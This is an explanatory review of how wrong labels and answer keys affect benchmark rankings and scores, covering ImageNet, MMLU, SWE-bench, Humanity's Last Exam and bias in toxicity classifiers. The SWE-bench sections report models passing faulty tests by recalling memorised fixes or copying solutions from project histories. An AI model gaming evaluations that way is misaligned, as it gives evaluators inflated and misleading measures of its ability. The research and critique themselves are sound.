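| SigLIP2 | Captions | 85.8% | 6 | 88.4% | 4 |
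| SigLIP | Captions | 84.9% | 7 | 87.9% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model | 72.5% | 8 | 77.6% | 8 |

The top two models kept their ranks, but the next five changed places. A model overtakes another when its extra gain from the correction exceeds the original gap between them. EfficientNetV2 led SigLIP2 by 1.25 points on the original labels, but it gained only 1.16 points from the correction while SigLIP2 gained 2.61, so it ended up 0.20 points behind. The largest gap that the correction reversed was 1.6 points, between DINOv3 and SigLIP. GPT-5.4 started too far behind for its larger gain to change its rank.

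Kisel and colleagues found further signs that supervised models had learned some of the old errors. EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall, but 12th on images whose single correct label differed from the original. InternVL3.5, a language model that ranked 11th overall, came first on these images. Trained annotators made the new labels, so the pattern that Northcutt's team found was not just a result of asking crowdworkers to check one model's guesses.

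The formula for p also applies to these newer models. Among images with one correct label, SigLIP2-g beat EVA-02 by 7.0 points where the original label was wrong and trailed it by 2.7 points where the original label was right. Wrongly labelled images would have to make up about 28% of the total for SigLIP2-g to take the lead, but they made up about 9%.

Some published benchmarks do contain that many errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied benchmarks whose builders kept only images that existing models got wrong. This makes a test harder, but it also collects mislabeled images, because a model that identifies such an image correctly is marked wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

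Even there, the order of models mostly held. When Guo accepted only the categories that human annotators had found in each image, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.93 on Kendall's tau, which equals 1 for identical orders, so about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. The ten best models moved by at most two places, which could still be enough to change the winner. The best model's accuracy on images with a valid category rose by only one point, because it gained credit for answers that had been marked wrong but lost credit for naming objects that weren't there.

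### Why many wrong labels leave the order alone

Many of ImageNet's wrong labels count against every model equally, so they don't change the ranking. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 supervised models in one comparison got wrong when scored against the original labels. Of the images annotators could decide on, 61% had wrong labels. These make up about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set.

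When models give different answers on mislabeled examples, the label errors can still cancel out if each model matches about as many of the wrong labels as its rivals do. They don't cancel out if one model has learned to predict the wrong labels and its rival hasn't, and Dorner and Hardt's theorem on single labels doesn't hold in that case either.

A team can check whether label errors change which of two leading models ranks first by correcting a random sample of the items on which they disagree. If the corrections favour the lower-ranked model by more than the original gap, the ranking is wrong. Sampling only the items that a third model flags as suspicious would take less work, but it risks favouring whichever of the two is more similar to the third.

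### What a stable ranking can hide

Correcting label errors can leave the ranking unchanged if all the models make the same mistakes as the labels. For example, most ImageNet images labeled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets. If every model also labels pet ferrets this way, all the models lose the same points when someone corrects the labels, so their order stays the same. Such overlap is plausible, since Recht and colleagues found that many of the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 made the same errors.

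A stable ranking can also reflect a response bias instead of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. On one part of POPE, the correction nearly doubled the number of wrong "yes" answers counted for most models. The rankings for precision and recall stayed roughly the same, but both followed how often each model answered "yes".

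A ranking also doesn't show how well the best model works. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet gives much stronger support for claims about which models are better than for claims about how often they are right. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching web captions, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to ImageNet's builders choosing images by looking at them, which favoured simple, stereotypical pictures of each category.

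## How far can scores on current language-model benchmarks be trusted?

Errors in an answer key distort a model's score even when they don't change its rank. This matters little when models score 60% but a great deal when they score above 90%.

### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has four options per question, one of them correct, and its answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly will score 94%, because it disagrees with the key wherever the key is wrong. The table gives scores for some weaker models, assuming that each is equally accurate on all questions and picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs.

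| Questions the model gets right | Score | Share of recorded mistakes that are on questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.2% | 12% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 38% |
| 97% | 91.2% | 68% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 100% |

Most of the weakest model's recorded mistakes are real. For the model that is right 97% of the time, about two-thirds of the recorded mistakes are on questions with a wrong answer key, so its real failures are hard to pick out.

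A score of 96% on this benchmark would be suspicious. To reach it, a model would have to match at least a third of the wrong keys, even if it answered every other question correctly. A model that errs on a question with a wrong key may happen to pick the option in the key, but a model that is right 97% of the time would do this on only about 1% of the wrong keys. More matches than that suggest that the benchmark's answers were in the model's training data, or that the model learned from the same faulty source as the key. The estimate that 6% of the keys are wrong may also have been too high.

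Audits also count faults that don't always make a perfect model lose the point. If two options are equally good, the model may still pick the one in the key. A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong when the key is right. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key is "4". Subtracting an audit's error rate from 100 therefore gives only a rough ceiling on scores.

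### What experts found in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including exam papers, quizzes and textbook material. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where possible. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions, which make up MMLU-Redux, had a fault. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole benchmark are faulty.

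Many of the faults came from copying. In College Chemistry, when a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A and option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In one logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two mean the same thing. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions and a wrong answer key for about a third.

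Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank when they left out the faulty questions. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to first, but these ranks exaggerate the change because 16th was out of more than fifty models and first was out of ten. Among those ten, Llama moved from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the best of the ten models answered about three more of them correctly than the worst.

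Some of the other changes can't be due to wrong answer keys. In Human Sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 37% to 94% when the researchers left out the faulty questions. Leaving them out could only raise the score that much if more than 60% of the questions were faulty, a higher share than in Virology. It seems more likely that the score rose because of a difference in how the researchers extracted the model's answers from its text.

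In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the recorded answers. That explanation is reasonable for logic but weaker for law, where a question can be faulty just because it doesn't say that US law applies. A model that assumes US law will give the expected answer without having memorised it.

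### When every model disagrees with the key

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. They counted a question as disputed if all 12 models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the key was wrong in all 63.

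One disputed question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only domestic production.

Experts had already found 34 of the 63 wrong keys for MMLU-Redux, so the models added 29. The experts had corrected 85 keys in total among these questions, and the models missed 51 of them because they didn't all agree on one answer against the key. If both searches covered the same questions and found errors independently, the standard estimate of the total is 85 × 63 / 34, or about 158 wrong keys, which is 2.9% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, since both methods tend to find the most obvious errors. The 6.49% from MMLU-Redux is higher partly because it includes unclear questions.

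Automatically replacing an answer key whenever the models agree on a different answer would be a mistake. In two of the 63 cases, the models' shared answer wasn't right either, because one question had no fully correct option and the experts chose a third answer for the other. Models also learn from much the same text, so they can share a misconception, as ImageNet's crowdworkers did. If a team made that misconception the new key, the benchmark would reward it and penalise any later model that answered correctly.

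*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) holds that when models unanimously disagree with an answer key, this is a reason to review the question but not evidence of an error. That is too strict for MMLU, where all 63 of the disputed keys that Yue and Vance could settle were wrong. But most MMLU questions are easy for current models, and on harder questions their agreement is weaker evidence of an error.

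Agreement among AI models can be weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models have consulted one another. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports a comparison on medical questions. When several AI agents answered separately, they were unanimous on 72% of questions, and their unanimous answers matched the key 80% of the time. After consulting one another, they were unanimous on 95% of questions, but those answers matched the key only 73% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the key. Even so, anyone who uses models to check a key should have them answer separately.

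*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a more careful design, again with medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each of 612 questions itself before judging the answer key, without seeing how any other model had answered. The researchers had mixed in questions that all 12 of their models got right, to see whether Claude would dispute those keys too.

| Questions | Number checked | Keys or questions still judged faulty after a second look |
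|---|---|---|
| All 12 models got them wrong | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All 12 models got them right | 60 | 0 |

Leaving out the 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. The zero in the last row shows that Claude wasn't objecting at random, but it can't show that those 60 keys are right, because Claude may make the same mistakes as the other models. Of the 60 faults in the middle row, only four were plainly wrong keys, and most of the rest were ambiguous questions on which a doctor might disagree with Claude. The researchers have released all of the disputed questions for clinicians to review.

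Human review of error lists produced by language models is worthwhile. In November 2026 a widely shared post reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had found in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few familiar papers from the list. Torrey judged that the supposed error in the first was at most a generous description of how well simulations matched observations. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's own errors.

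### When tests are the answer key

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so the answer key is usually a set of tests that run the model's code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real software projects. Each task gives the model a problem report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the problem. The model must change the code without seeing the tests. The changed code must pass both the tests that check the fix and the tests that check that nothing else has broken.

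The original SWE-bench tests came from the programmer's own fix and often accepted only that fix. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. It stopped using the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, equal to 16% of the whole set.

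In one of these tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. The three engineers who screened each task probably missed such faults because a test looks reasonable when read next to the solution it was written for. The faults show up when someone tries a different solution, and by 2026 OpenAI had thousands of failed attempts to examine.

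If the 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, and OpenAI found signs that some of it came from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. Remembering such details can let a model pass a faulty test. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

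OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this benchmark, which Scale AI built and which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

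An automatic filter analysed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had AI agents run the tests for these tasks and search each project for conventions that might settle an unclear instruction. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

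| Fault | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The tests insist on details that the instructions don't mention | Too low |
| The tests check for features that the instructions leave out | Too low |
| The instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes | Too high |

The last fault is easy to overlook because nobody complains when a model passes. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% for the agents' route. Other coding benchmarks have this fault too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites work in which extra tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

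The engineers counted about 25% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks as having a main fault that should make correct work fail. A perfect programmer would then score about 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the faulty tasks. It may have inferred the missing requirement from nearby code, remembered the original fix, or found that fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Since some faults raise scores and others lower them, nobody can say whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

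The 30% figure is uncertain. OpenAI looked closely only at the tasks its filter had flagged, so it may have missed faults in the other 445. But the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they saw, which may have made them more likely to find faults. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch.

### Questions that experts wrote

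Experts have written several benchmarks from scratch in other fields, and the answer keys contain many errors. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, reports that the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then cut these down in two rounds.

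As in ImageNet-Hard, keeping only the questions that models fail keeps questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% had a wrong key. If the models' answers to all 2,100 of those were marked wrong, the miskeyed questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that got through. The reviewers would have to find them among questions chosen for being difficult.

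Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the whole set for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts separately proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and 1,143 were revised. The other 689 remain uncertain.

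Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answer keys were wrong. The table gives models' accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
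|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models' scores rose by 8 to 12 points after the changes, but their order stayed the same apart from one tie. Comparing the gain on all questions with the gain on the changed ones implies that about a quarter of the questions were changed.

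All seven models scored higher on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole, Grok by 14 points. This is consistent with the effect of the entry rule, since a question with a wrong key could get into HLE without being hard, and models can often answer it once the key is corrected. But models also helped to find the faults and suggest the corrections, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that the corrections are right, although Zhai and colleagues partly present them as such.

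Experts can also disagree about how to interpret a question. One HLE question concerns a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asks how often the larger model accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was below 100%, because rounding on real hardware makes the two copies differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate could reasonably defend the original answer.

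Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The problems typically take a specialist hours to solve, and sometimes days. In May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After a human review, Epoch released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

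Having experts write benchmark questions mostly replaces clerical errors, such as the missing option D or missing equation in MMLU questions, with errors in long derivations and obscure facts. Finding one of these may take another specialist as long as answering the question. Zhai and colleagues ran into this difficulty in engineering and the humanities, where they could not determine whether the answer was right for roughly three-quarters of the questions that failed their first check.

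Publishing a benchmark's questions helps people find errors but also lets developers train models on them. Outsiders could recheck HLE because its 2,500 questions are public, though its makers also keep a private set to detect memorisation. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so others depend on it to find errors in the rest. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch deserves credit for announcing the errors before it had corrected them and for keeping the first version available. Scores from before June 2026 are for that version, and people who still compare them with newer scores risk being misled.

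### Small sets with almost no errors

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined easy benchmarks that researchers had stopped using because models scored about 95%. They wanted to test the common assumption that the remaining mistakes were label errors. They gave several leading models up to 600 questions from each of 15 benchmarks and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. A perfect score should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

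| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or corrected | Average mistakes per model, before | Average mistakes per model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

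Bad questions and answer keys accounted for about four-fifths of the recorded mistakes on SQuAD2.0 and SVAMP, which fits the common assumption, but nearly all the mistakes on the last two benchmarks were the models' own. GSM8K fell in between. One Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but nobody could have seen these failures in the original scores.

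Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors in the answer key that every model matched, because they reviewed only questions that at least one model answered differently from the key. Reviewing only these questions also slightly inflates the models' scores, because it removes an ambiguous question if any model chose a different reading from the key's, but keeps it if every model chose the key's reading.

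Platinum sets are small because people have to check them. The cleaned version of GSM8K has 274 questions. A model that makes no mistakes on it could still have a true error rate of about 1%, since a model that errs once in a hundred questions has roughly a 6% chance of a perfect score. A difference between two mistakes and three is too small to show which model is better. A small, clean set can therefore show whether a model still fails at something easy, but it cannot rank models with similar scores. Correct answer keys also do not guarantee that the questions test the skill in the benchmark's name, and many papers in the 2025 validity survey offered no evidence that their questions did.

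## Do trained models take on the bias in their labels?

Label errors can affect a model's behaviour as well as its score. A model takes on its annotators' mistakes mainly when they follow a pattern it can detect. The best-studied case is software that detects abusive posts, which flags African American English more often than other English. There is fairly direct evidence that labels cause part of the difference. In medical imaging and chatbots, more of the bias may come from how researchers chose the examples, or from the model they started with.

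### Errors a model can ignore and errors it learns

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmless comments in one dialect, and annotators have wrongly marked 150 of them as abusive. If the errors are random, about 85% of the labels are right for every kind of harmless comment. A model that learns the most likely label for each kind will classify all 1,000 comments as harmless.

Now suppose that all 150 errors are on comments containing one dialect word, which appears in 180 of the harmless comments. Five out of six harmless comments with that word are labelled "abusive", so the model learns to flag the word. It flags all 180 comments, including the 30 that the annotators labelled correctly.

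The table shows how each model would do on another 1,000 harmless comments if annotators made the same kind of errors in the test set.

| | Random errors | Errors tied to one word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments that annotators mark abusive | 150 | 150 |
| Harmless comments that the model flags | 0 | 180 |
| Model's score against the annotators' labels | 85% | 97% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 82% |

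The model that flags the dialect word scores higher than one that calls all of these comments harmless, which would get only 85% on the same test, so its builders have no reason to look for a fault.

Random errors can also do harm if they are more common in one dialect than in another. Suppose annotators wrongly flag 15% of harmless comments in one dialect and 2% in the rest. A model that reports probabilities may then give every harmless comment in that dialect a 15% chance of being abusive, and a website that hides anything above 10% would hide them all. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) built a teaching tool that lets users move this threshold and see the effect. Ghimire also found that the widely used model toxic-bert rated text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English.

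### A simulation with known answers

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated data with known correct labels to measure how each kind of error affects a model's true accuracy. They generated 3,000 examples, each with one feature and one of five labels, and made 200 versions in which they corrupted the labels as a human annotator might. The kappa between two simulated annotators ranged from 0 to 1 across these versions. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 examples and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

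When the label errors were random, the network was more accurate than its score suggested, because some of its correct answers were counted as wrong on the test. When the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and below a certain kappa its score was higher than its true accuracy. If the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55, a level many researchers would already distrust, but if the feature predicted it weakly, it could happen even above 0.8, the usual standard for good data.

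Real annotators could plausibly overuse a label in this way. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "yeah" in a conversation, which may express agreement or only show that someone is listening. An annotator could easily give almost every "yeah" the same one of these two labels. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one annotator's labels predict another's on the items where the two disagree. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. The test can miss patterns, though, including any mistakes that both annotators make.

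### African American English and the "offensive" label

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in real labels. African American English is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. People unfamiliar with it can mistake its ordinary phrases for insults. Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an equivalent phrase in the dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

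The researchers studied two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The 2017 collection has 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". Its builders began their search for tweets with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. The 2018 collection has 99,996 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

Twitter users rarely state their race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data about race. In the 2017 dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech". In the 2018 dataset, its correlation with "abusive" was about 0.35.

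They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets from the same dataset. They also applied it to two other collections, one sorted by estimated dialect and the other by the race that users had reported in a survey. For the held-out tweets, the table gives the share that the classifier wrongly flagged. The other collections had no toxicity labels, so the table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the label.

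| Tweets | "Offensive" (2017 dataset) | "Abusive" (2018 dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| Held-out, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Other tweets, African American English | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Other tweets, white-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Other tweets, African American authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Other tweets, white authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

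The 2017 classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators hadn't called offensive. Because its overall error rate on the dialect was only 5.7%, those tweets made up at most about 12% of the dialect's tweets in the test (5.7 / 46.3). Annotators had therefore called at least about 88% of the dialect's tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. A team that compared only accuracy between dialects would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American English.

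### What annotators know about the author

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label tweets differently when prompted to consider dialect or race. Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

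| What workers saw | Could this offend anyone? | Does this offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and a prompt about race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. Because the groups saw the same tweets, these differences are good evidence that missing context causes some of the "offensive" labels. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white.

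Labels can also reflect annotators' own beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A team could look for this pattern in a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels.

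### Two objections

One objection is that the tweets' dialect was only estimated. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from writing "tricky and contended". In the collection with self-reported race, the estimated dialect had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American. The results for self-reported race don't use this estimate, and they show a smaller gap. Tweets by African American authors were about 1.5 times as likely to get the label "offensive" as tweets by white authors, compared with about twice as likely for tweets estimated to be in African American English.

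Another objection is that Sap and colleagues assumed the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, which they said would take a deep understanding of social norms to check. If people who use the dialect swear more on Twitter, some of the gap between tweets in the other collections could reflect real differences in language. The errors on held-out tweets are harder to explain this way. If annotators were too quick to call the dialect offensive, the tweets they still considered inoffensive probably were inoffensive, and the classifier flagged nearly half of them.

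Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, point out that the 2017 dataset's definition of "offensive" covers any profanity, harmful or not. By that definition, a classifier that flags friends swearing at each other is correct. Using its output to decide which posts to remove is a mistake, much like the health systems' use of cost to measure need in an earlier example.

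Harris and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same two datasets and applied them to tweets in African American English. The share of tweets flagged fell by roughly 20% to 30% when they replaced swear words with milder ones, while the dialect's grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly reproduced the result for swearing, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools on tweets, YouTube material and interviews. Most remained biased against expressions from the dialect after controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning, so swearing doesn't explain the whole gap.

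Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found this gap when they trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. Every classifier flagged African American English at a substantially higher rate. The builders of several collections searched for the same kinds of words, so the gap could come from how the tweets were sampled, how they were labelled, or both.

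### Changing the labels and keeping the tweets

The most direct test of whether labels cause the bias is to change some of them and retrain the model on the same tweets. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* with 86,000 tweets from the 2018 dataset, after merging "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic".

Researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets that were labeled toxic as white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic, because they assumed that a tweet and its translation should have the same label. This changed 954 labels, about 12% of the toxic labels on African American English tweets and 1% of the whole dataset. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of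 them.

They compared this with methods that do not change the labels. One trains the model to rely less on dialect. Another keeps only the third of the training examples that are hardest for a model to learn.

| Training data or method | Non-toxic tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
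| Training to rely less on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| 954 labels changed | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing 1% of the labels reduced the racial gap by about a third, from 5.4 points to 3.7, while the other two methods barely reduced it. The relabeling result is the best evidence that toxicity models learn a racial bias from their labels, because the tweets and the model's design stayed the same.

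The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers changed labels only from toxic to non-toxic, and doing this to any 954 toxic tweets in the dialect would probably have lowered the number of flags. Relabelling 954 such tweets chosen at random would have been a useful control. Second, the racial gap comes from a sample of 12,000 tweets. If the sample had the same mix of authors as the survey it came from, only about 1,100 of those tweets were by African Americans, and the drop from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets.

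About two-thirds of the gap remained. It may come partly from wrong labels the method missed, and partly from the choice of tweets, RoBERTa (the language model used as the starting point), or real differences in what people wrote.

### ImageNet's categories of people

The full ImageNet collection once had 2,832 categories of people. *Excavating AI* (2019), an essay by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, drew attention to the insulting ones. A child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser", and a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic". Crowdworkers had checked these photographs, but a picture can't establish that a child is a failure, however many people agree on the label.

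Crawford and Paglen launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where a model trained on these categories labelled visitors' photographs, sometimes with racist or misogynistic terms. ImageNet's creators were also reviewing the categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive and removed them, along with about 600,000 images. They found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories described something a picture could readily show. In the categories they checked for balance, women, people with dark skin and people over 40 were underrepresented.

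Publishing a stranger's photograph with an insulting label harms that person whether or not anyone trains a model on it. ImageNet Roulette showed that a model trained on such labels will repeat them, as expected, since it could only output labels from its training data. The project didn't measure whether the model applied insulting labels to some groups more often than others. Most models that researchers call "ImageNet models" weren't trained on these labels, because the 1,000-category benchmark includes only three categories of people: baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers.

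### Chest X-rays labelled by software

ChestX-ray14 is a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017. Its builders used software to extract labels for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from the radiologists' reports. They estimated that the labels were more than 90% accurate, but they were measuring how well the software extracted findings from the reports. When the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined a sample of the images, he found that positive labels were correct less often than the documentation had suggested, typically by 10% to 30%.

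A radiologist writing a report may leave out a condition they already know about, or name a disease because of the patient's history rather than anything visible in the image. Software that extracts labels from reports can therefore read every report correctly and still produce labels that don't match the images. A model trained on such labels may learn how radiologists write reports as well as what diseases look like.

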